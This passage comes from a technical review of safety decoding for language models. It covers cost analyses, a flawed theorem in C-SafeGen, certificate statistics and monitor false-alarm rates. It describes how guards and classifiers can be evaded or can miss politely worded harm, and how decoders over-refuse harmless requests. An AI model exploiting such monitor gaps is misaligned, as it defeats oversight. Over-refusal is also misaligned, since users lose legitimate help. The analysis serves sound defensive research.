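Another option is to score the current prefix first and compare candidates only when the risk is high. If this happens at one step in ten, the predictor again needs 580 token evaluations. BRT-Align saves work in the same way. However, this method can miss a sudden drop in survival probability. From a prefix with a survival probability of 0.95, there can be up to a 5% chance that the next token is doomed, and the risk is then detected too late to prevent a violation.

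The decoder can also stop at the first candidate that passes, as the value filter does. If a share Z of draws pass and the decoder draws the other K − 1 candidates only after a rejection, this takes

1 + (1 − Z)(K − 1)

evaluations per step on average. With Z = 0.98 and K = 20, that is 1.38 per step, or 276 for the whole answer. The price is that the decoder may accept a token just above the threshold when a much safer one was just as likely. Exact conditioning allows the same saving if the decoder accepts each drawn token with probability h, which takes 1/h(s) draws on average from a prefix s. ARGS does not, because it has to find the highest score.

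Einbinder and colleagues measured the filter's speed with Mistral 7B on HH-RLHF. Here α is the permitted share of unnecessary interventions, and the figures are tokens per second:

| α | K = 10 | K = 20 | K = 40 | K = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 70.0 | 70.3 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
| 0.45 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 61.7 | 56.5 |
| 0.85 | 48.8 | 47.7 | 44.7 | 40.0 |

Speed depends more on the number of rejections than on the number of candidates, K. At K = 40, the strictest setting was 35% slower than the most lenient, while at α = 0.05 an eightfold increase in K reduced speed by only 5%. K had no discernible effect on harmlessness or helpfulness, so ten candidates were enough in these tests. A second implementation, built on the serving software vLLM, was faster. Its speed was about the same at both values of α tested but fell as K grew, as one would expect if it scores all K candidates at every step.

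### Masks and grammars

For a finite automaton, a program can compute every mask before generation starts, using one bit for each pair of state and token. With 50,000 states and 128,000 tokens, the masks take 6.4 billion bits, or 800 MB, and the program then only has to look up a mask at each token. If that is too much memory, the program can compute each mask when it first reaches the state and store it.

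A context-free grammar makes this harder because the mask also depends on the stack, which can take unlimited forms. But a program can tell whether many tokens are permitted without reading the whole stack. Inside a quoted string, for example, an ordinary letter is always permitted. The program can classify such tokens in advance and check only the rest during generation, such as a token made of several closing brackets.

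This check depends on the text so far but not on the model's logits, so the CPU can prepare the mask while the GPU computes them. The mask adds no delay if it is ready before the logits. With one user and 21 ms per pass, the CPU has plenty of time, but with 64 users in a batch, it has to prepare 64 masks during a pass that may not take much longer.

The way a developer writes the grammar can also change the cost. *Attention Meets Reachability* compares two grammars that both permit every string of the letters a and b:

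- S → aS | bS | nothing
- S → SS | a | b (with a separate rule for the empty string)

The two grammars give the same mask but require different amounts of work. Under the first, each string has exactly one parse, meaning one way to derive it from the rules, and the work per letter is constant. Under the second, a string can split into two parts at any point, and so can each part. A program that keeps all parses has to record t(t − 1)/2 new splits when the t-th letter arrives, so the work per letter grows with the square of the position and the total grows with the cube of the length. Letter 200 adds 19,900 splits, which brings the total to 1.3 million. Over 2,000 letters, the total is 1.3 billion.

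*Attention Meets Reachability* also proves that this growth is unavoidable on some small ambiguous grammars for any engine that stores all parses for quick retrieval. The result does not apply to an engine that discards the parses. A mask depends only on whether a completion exists, and one always exists for these two grammars.

Redundant rules have a milder effect. In a grammar for strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's, one unnecessary symbol raises the number of compiled states from 8 to 15. An engine that scans all its states at every step then does nearly twice as much scanning. Developers can avoid both problems by rewriting the grammar.

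Lookahead with a hidden Markov model needs a table of forecasts as well as a mask. Computing it takes work proportional to

n × D × H²

for n output tokens, D arrows in the automaton and H hidden states. By this formula, a model with a sixteenth as many hidden states, such as the smaller one that Dang and colleagues tested, needs 256 times less work.

Combining rules in a single automaton takes much more memory and computation than keeping them separate, because the automaton needs a state for every pair of original states. For a median household task in Meta-Ctrl, one automaton for both format and actions would have 350 million states, and its table would take 107 TB. Two separate automata have 57,000 states in total, need 1.6 GB and take about 1,900 times less arithmetic. These figures fit automata of roughly 50,000 and 7,000 states, since merging multiplies their sizes.

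### Measured times

Yidou-Weng and colleagues compared Meta-Ctrl with greedy decoding on 12 household tasks, handling one request at a time. Median time per token was 20.6 ms with the constraints and 20.9 ms without. The extra arithmetic can't make the model faster, so the difference is presumably noise, and the lookahead adds no measurable time.

Building the automata for each task took a median of 2.3 seconds for the format and 0.7 seconds for the actions. A typical plan has about 43 tokens and takes 0.9 seconds to write, so a new task takes more than four times as long as it would without constraints. A service that reuses the same rules can build the automata once and store them. Peak memory was 32 GiB, about half of it for the language model.

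Karnik and Bansal report seconds per response, averaged over 100 random prompts:

| Model | SAP | RE-Control | BRT-Align, recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.56 | 3.03 | 0.79 |
| Llama2-7b | 1.75 | 5.76 | 0.91 |
| Ministral-8B | 1.94 | 4.09 | 1.16 |
| Falcon-7B | 2.08 | 3.30 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.67 | 11.73 | 2.40 |

BRT-Align is 3.3 to 6.3 times as fast as RE-Control. It is about twice as fast as SAP on three models, but only 11% faster on gpt-oss-20b. Karnik and Bansal explain that RE-Control and SAP compute gradients, while BRT-Align only samples perturbations and scores them.

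The paper gives no time for the unsteered models, so the table doesn't show how much BRT-Align slows generation. The times are per response, so a method that tends to write shorter replies would also look faster. Since these models answer most random prompts safely, BRT-Align may have had little steering to do. It would search more often and take longer on jailbreak attempts.

Ant Group reports that a probe that only monitors generation adds less than 0.5% to the serving time of the base model, Ling-3.0-flash. This is the developer's figure for its own implementation, but it is plausible for a small network that reads the model's hidden states. The figure covers only detection, because the probe scores only the token that the model has written. A decoder that compares candidates after the probe raises an alarm needs additional time to do so.

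The four sets of measurements can't be ranked against each other:

| Method | Reported unit | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Ctrl | Time per token, one request at a time | The unconstrained model |
| BRT-Align | Time per response | Two other steering methods |
| Value-filtered decoding | Tokens per second | Three other steering methods |
| SingProbe | Percentage of added serving time | The base model alone |

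At α = 0.05, the value filter's speed works out to about 14 ms per token, compared with 20.6 ms for Meta-Ctrl, but the base models and software differ, so the gap may not be due to the decoding method at all. Comparisons within one paper are more reliable. Einbinder and colleagues describe their filter, ARGS, CARDS and the Gibbs rule as relatively competitive in speed, with the filter and CARDS slowing slightly at stricter settings. All four used the same predictor, so this is weak evidence of how fast ARGS or CARDS would run with the separate reward models they originally used.

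### Labels and new models

Training a predictor moves the sampling to before deployment. For HH-RLHF, Einbinder and colleagues sampled 24 responses to each of 5,000 prompts, which gave the judge 120,000 responses to label. For each of their other two datasets, they sampled 16 responses per prompt, or 80,000 per dataset. If a response has 200 tokens, the HH-RLHF set takes 24 million tokens to generate. Writing four answers with rollouts for every candidate would take slightly more, so a predictor saves tokens almost immediately.

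Using rollouts as training labels also takes a lot of compute. Sampling sixteen rollouts from every prefix of a 200-token response takes about 318,000 tokens, so labeling 120,000 such responses would take 38 billion.

For BRT-Align's labels, a text classifier has to score every prefix of a response. If it starts from the beginning each time, it reads 20,100 tokens in total for one 200-token response. Sampling continuations would take far more tokens, and the classifier is also a small model.

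When the base model changes, the developer of a survival predictor has to collect and label new outputs. Karnik and Bansal built a separate dataset and trained a separate value network for each of their five models. A detector of harm already present in the text is easier to adapt to a new model because its labels depend only on the text. Ant Group's 29 probes can therefore share labelled data, but the developer still has to run the texts through each base model to get its hidden states and then train a small probe on them.

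Automata take even less work to move to a new model. To train hidden Markov models for Meta-Ctrl, Yidou-Weng and colleagues sampled up to a million outputs for each combination of benchmark and task type. Much of this sampling was redundant. At a temperature of 0.1, 95,665 samples for one task type contained only 58 different action sequences. They then moved the system to two newer models without training, by treating all continuations as equally likely and changing about 40 lines of code for each model. Qwen3-8B reached the goal in 90.7% of household tasks and Gemma-3-12B in 89.4%, compared with 50.8% and 47.5% without constraints.

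The methods also differ in how much work a rule change takes. Meta-Ctrl needs a new automaton, which takes about three seconds to build. A survival predictor has to be retrained, and the judge must first relabel all 120,000 stored responses.

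## Checking that the decoder does what it promises

Papers on decoding use "guarantee" for claims of very different strength. A mask for a formal rule excludes all violations, while the calibrated value filter is guaranteed only to leave most safe outputs alone. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) offers an intermediate guarantee, an upper limit on a decoder's average risk that holds with a stated confidence.

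| Kind of guarantee | Example | What it promises | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain under a formal rule | Length-aware mask | Every output obeys the rule | The rule captures the harm, and a valid output fits within the length limit |
| Certain relative to a cost model | InferenceGuard's theorem | Every reply stays within the allowance | The cost model is right, and the search finds an optimal policy |
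| On average | Gibbs rule with a minimum average c | At least a share c of outputs is safe | Survival probabilities are exact |
| With stated confidence | Kang and colleagues | The average risk over prompts is below a limit | The guard model is right, and later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts |
| On unnecessary interventions only | Calibrated value filter | The decoder disturbs at most a share α of safe outputs | Later prompts come from the same source as the calibration prompts |

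The average guarantee for the Gibbs rule follows from a short proof by Einbinder and colleagues. Suppose that from every prefix it reaches, the decoder keeps the average survival probability after the next token at c or above. At the last token, this average is the share of safe outputs, so that share is at least c. The same argument applies at each earlier step, back to the prompt. No decoder can meet the condition after a doomed prefix like C. Even where the condition holds, c = 0.9 allows up to one in ten outputs to violate the constraint.

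### C-SafeGen: checking claims and certifying the result

C-SafeGen consists of a decoder and a statistical test. The decoder works as follows:

1. The base model writes until it reaches the end of a claim, meaning a stretch of text with a complete meaning. The program uses a shortcut to find these points. It marks one wherever the model gives a full stop, a line break or another ending token a high enough probability, as long as the claim has a minimum length.
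2. A guard model, which scores text for categories such as "violence" and "safe", reads the prompt and the reply so far. The decoder takes the lowest score of any acceptable category, subtracts the highest score of any unacceptable one, and rejects the claim if the difference is α_b or less.
3. After a rejection, the decoder deletes the claim and writes it again. The guard keeps its stored keys and values for the earlier claims, so it has to process only the new text.
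4. If the decoder has discarded more than a set number of tokens, it switches to "safe resampling", which adds noise to the base model's stored keys and values or masks some of them to get more varied text.

If the guard's only categories are "safe" and "unsafe" and their scores add up to 1, a claim needs a safe score above 0.9 when α_b = 0.8. Kang and colleagues write that α_b = 1 enforces the guard strictly and that α_b = 0 is the same as greedy decoding. Under their formula, however, α_b = 1 would reject every claim, and α_b = 0 would still reject any claim whose safe score is no higher than its unsafe score.

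The guard checks only text the model has already written, so the decoder has no lookahead and relies on backtracking. In the toy case, if each token counts as a claim, A, B and C all pass. After A or B, the decoder rewrites the second token until it gets the safe ending. After C, it never finishes, because no ending is safe and it goes back only to the end of the last accepted claim, which is C itself.

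Kang and colleagues state as a theorem that, without safe resampling, their decoder samples exactly from the base model's acceptable outputs. They assume that an acceptable output exists and that a reply with an unacceptable claim stays unacceptable. The toy case meets both assumptions but contradicts the theorem. Of the outputs that the decoder finishes, 62.5% begin with A and 37.5% with B, the same shares that a hard mask gives. Exact sampling would give 17.2% and 82.8%.

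The error is in how the proof treats repeated attempts. If a claim fails with probability u, rewriting it until it passes divides the probability of each passing claim by 1 − u. The proof omits this division and instead applies a single correction to the whole output. The two calculations agree only if the product of the pass rates is the same along every acceptable path, but here it is 0.1 for A and 0.8 for B. Rejection sampling of whole replies avoids this error and also escapes from C, but it discards good claims along with bad ones.

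#### What the certificate covers

The statistical test does not rely on that theorem, and it works for any decoder. It defines the risk of a reply as 1 minus the guard's score for "safe". The developer runs the finished decoder on N calibration prompts and computes the average risk R̂. The certified limit is the smaller of the two values of r that solve

exp(−N × [R̂ log(R̂/r) + (1 − R̂) log((1 − R̂)/(1 − r))]) = δ

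e × P(Bin(N, r) ≤ ⌈N × R̂⌉) = δ,

where Bin(N, r) is a binomial count and the brackets mean rounding up. Each left-hand side is an upper bound on the chance of seeing an average as low as R̂ if the true average were r. The test is a relative of the Clopper-Pearson limit that also accepts scores between 0 and 1. With 500 prompts, an average risk of 2% and δ = 5%, the certified limit is about 3.8%.

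Kang and colleagues prove a limit on the average risk over prompts, although they word it as a limit on the risk of each reply. An average risk of 2% could mean that the decoder always gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 50 and never to the others.

A second result lets the developer choose among settings by testing each one separately and dividing δ among them. For 20 settings and a total δ of 5%, each gets 0.25%, which raises the limit in the example from 3.8% to about 4.8%. The developer can then use any setting that passes, because with 95% confidence all the passing settings meet the target.

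#### Results

Kang and colleagues tested their decoder on harmful requests from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, with attack strings optimized against the base models, which they call Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-13B. They compared it with ordinary sampling, two methods based on safety prompts, SafeDecoding, and choosing the safest of ten replies. Their decoder had the lowest average risk and the lowest certified limit throughout. The certified limits were close to the measured averages. With a target of 10%, the risk stayed below the target in every certified setting, and higher values of α_b gave lower and steadier risks.

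Choosing the safest of ten replies took more than 40 seconds per request, presumably because the program generated them one after another. Claim-based decoding took about 7 seconds, or less than 5 when it reused the guard's stored keys and values.

These results are less impressive than they look, because the same guard both rejects claims and measures the risk. A decoder that rewrites text until a guard approves it will score well with that guard. Helpfulness was not measured, so a decoder that produced harmless nonsense could have done equally well. The attack strings targeted the base model without the guard, so the tests do not show how the decoder would fare against an attacker who knows about both the model and the guard. Kang and colleagues warn that the certificate depends on the quality of the guard and may fail for new kinds of prompts.

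### A test on fresh prompts

A developer can test any of these decoders in the same way:

1. Fix the threshold, the number of candidates, the fallback, the length limit and the number of test prompts in advance.
2. Collect prompts that played no part in training or calibration. Include ordinary requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous.
3. Run the base model and the decoder on each prompt with the same random numbers. With a token filter, the two replies are then identical up to the first intervention. For methods that change every probability, a second run of the base model shows how much replies vary anyway.
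4. Have a judge that was not part of the training label both replies for safety and helpfulness, and have people check a random sample of its verdicts.
5. Report the results separately for prompts where the base model's reply was safe and where it was unsafe, together with the fallback rate and confidence limits.

The separate results matter because an overall improvement can hide new violations. In the HH-RLHF test of the value filter, the share of harmless replies rose from 84% to 93.5% at α = 0.45. Here is an invented breakdown of 1,000 replies that matches these totals:

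| Base model's reply | Safe with the decoder | Unsafe with the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Safe (840) | 820 | 20 |
| Unsafe (160) | 115 | 45 |

The totals would be the same if the filter had repaired only 95 unsafe replies and spoiled none. A developer would want to know which happened, because the 20 new violations might have gone to users who asked harmless questions. Einbinder and colleagues print six pairs of replies, of which three went from unsafe to safe and three from safe to unsafe, so the filter does spoil some replies. They chose the pairs as illustrations, so we can't use them to estimate how often either change occurs.

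Helpfulness also needs to be measured separately on prompts that already had safe replies. A drop there is a real loss, while a drop on other prompts may reflect refusals that the developer wanted.

The fallback rate measures how often the decoder broke its own rule, and the report should specify whether it counts replies or tokens. Einbinder and colleagues give standard errors that match a proportion of 200 replies, so their highest rate, about 70%, seems to mean that 70% of replies used the fallback at least once, not that 70% of tokens did. Both rates are useful, because a single token chosen by the fallback may be enough to commit a reply to a violation.

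With 200 replies, the sampling error is large. If 93.5% are harmless, 13 are not, and the two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the risk runs from about 3.5% to 11%. The report should also state whether a limit is one-sided. After 300 replies without a violation, the one-sided 95% limit is 1.0%, but the two-sided formula that Nazeri and colleagues use gives 1.2%.

The developer can extend these intervals from one prompt to a population of prompts by drawing a new prompt for each reply and using the same formula. Ten replies to each of 50 prompts are not 500 independent cases, because replies to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

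### One judge for training and testing

Both main learned methods in this area fail the requirement for a separate judge. Einbinder and colleagues use Llama 3.1 8B to label the training replies and score the final ones, and it is also one of their three base models. Karnik and Bansal use a single offensiveness classifier to define the margin their network learns, to set the correct answers for their monitor, and to measure the share of safe replies after steering. As with BarrierSteer, any harm the judge misses is therefore absent from both the training labels and the test results.

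The judge disagreed with Einbinder and colleagues' own labels on 24 of 280 replies, but they do not report how many of these were violations the judge missed. If the judge passed half of the 280 replies, and half of the disagreements were among those, then 12 of the 140 replies it passed, or 8.6%, were harmful. At the filter's safest settings on HH-RLHF, the judge still flagged about 4% of replies, so at that rate it could have missed about twice as much harm as it found.

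A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two classifiers trained on the same labelled data may share most of their errors, so people also need to read some of the replies.

### When most alarms are false

A monitor can catch nearly every violation and still be wrong most of the time. Let π be the share of outputs that are unsafe, c the share of unsafe outputs that the monitor catches, and f the share of safe outputs that it flags. The share of alarms that are correct is

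π × c / (π × c + (1 − π) × f).

BRT-Align's recursive monitor for Llama2-7b has c = 98.5% and f = 25%. By the classifier's count, 14% of that model's replies were unsafe on BeaverTails and 4% on UltraSafety, a set of jailbreak prompts. The table assumes that the monitor's error rates stay the same and adds a case with 1% unsafe replies, all per 100,000 replies:

| Unsafe share | Violations caught | Violations missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
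|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 13,790 | 210 | 21,500 | 39% |
| 4% | 3,940 | 60 | 24,000 | 14% |
| 1% | 985 | 15 | 24,750 | 4% |

The monitor is equally good in every row, but the share of correct alarms falls because there are fewer violations to find and slightly more safe replies to flag by mistake. At an unsafe share of 1%, f would have to be about 1% for even half the alarms to be correct.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what the decoder does after an alarm. If it only draws another token, a false alarm does little harm. If it refuses to answer, it blocks 24,750 harmless replies to stop 985 harmful ones. A slower second check on flagged replies can help. Suppose it confirms 95% of the real violations and 2% of the false alarms. If 1% of replies are unsafe, 936 violations and 495 false alarms remain, so 65% of the confirmed alarms are correct. This calculation assumes that the two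 checks make independent errors, which is unlikely if both rely on the same classifier.

For the same reason, developers should test a monitor on a realistic mix of prompts. If a test set had equal numbers of safe and unsafe replies, 80% of this monitor's alarms would be correct, compared with 4% when only 1% of replies are unsafe.

### Failures in use

A decoder that passes its tests can still fail after deployment. These are the main ways, with the signs to look for and the available remedies:

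| Failure | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The values describe the base model, not the altered one | Violations follow high survival estimates when the decoder finishes the text | Let the decoder finish sampled prefixes, then retrain and retest on the results |
| Prompts differ from those used for calibration, by chance or because of an attack | Intervention and fallback rates change, or one group of prompts has many more violations | Recalibrate on recent prompts, check groups separately, and test with people who try to defeat the decoder |
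| Harm appears beyond the horizon or across several turns | Short replies pass, but longer ones or whole conversations fail | Test at full length, judge the conversation so far, and carry any harm allowance into the next turn |
| The decoder refuses harmless requests | Helpfulness falls where replies were already safe | Add harmless requests that sound dangerous, and count a reply as successful only if it answers them |
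| The safety definition omits the real harm | People find harm in replies that the judge passed | Review random passed replies, and add classifiers for the missing kinds of harm |

The certificate from Kang and colleagues avoids the first problem because it measures replies from the complete decoder, including any fallback. The calibration of unnecessary interventions also stays valid because it concerns only what the base model would have written, but it does not limit violations.

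A small change in the mix of prompts can push the average risk well above its certified limit. Suppose the certified limit is 3.8%, and 5% of later prompts come from a source that the calibration did not cover. If every reply to those prompts were harmful, the average risk could reach 0.95 × 3.8% + 5% = 8.6%. An attacker can repeat whatever works, so the share of such prompts may not stay small.

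Risk also adds up over a conversation. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one in 20 replies is 18%. Checking each reply separately also misses harm that a user assembles from several answers that are each acceptable alone.

The definition of safety can cause unnecessary refusals. The judge in the value-filter experiments must label a reply unsafe if it contains a slur, even one that is partly masked or given as an example of what not to say. So when a forum moderator asks which words to block, no direct answer counts as safe. A decoder trained on these labels would tend to avoid answering, and its safety score would improve.

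The classifier can also miss harmful replies, which is harder to notice because it makes the results look good. UltraSafety consists of 3,000 jailbreak prompts written as harmful instructions, yet Karnik and Bansal found fewer unsafe replies on it (0.4% to 4.1%) than on BeaverTails or RealToxicityPrompts for all five models. Refusals may explain some of this, but the classifier detects offensive language, so it would miss dangerous instructions that are politely worded. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that their experiments do not cover misinformation, encouragement of self-harm or jailbreaks.

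Reading a random sample of the replies that the judge passed can reveal such a gap. If reviewers find no harm in 300 replies, the one-sided limit of 1.0% given above applies to the replies that the judge passes. That limit depends on the reviewers recognizing harm, which may require specialists for technical or medical advice.
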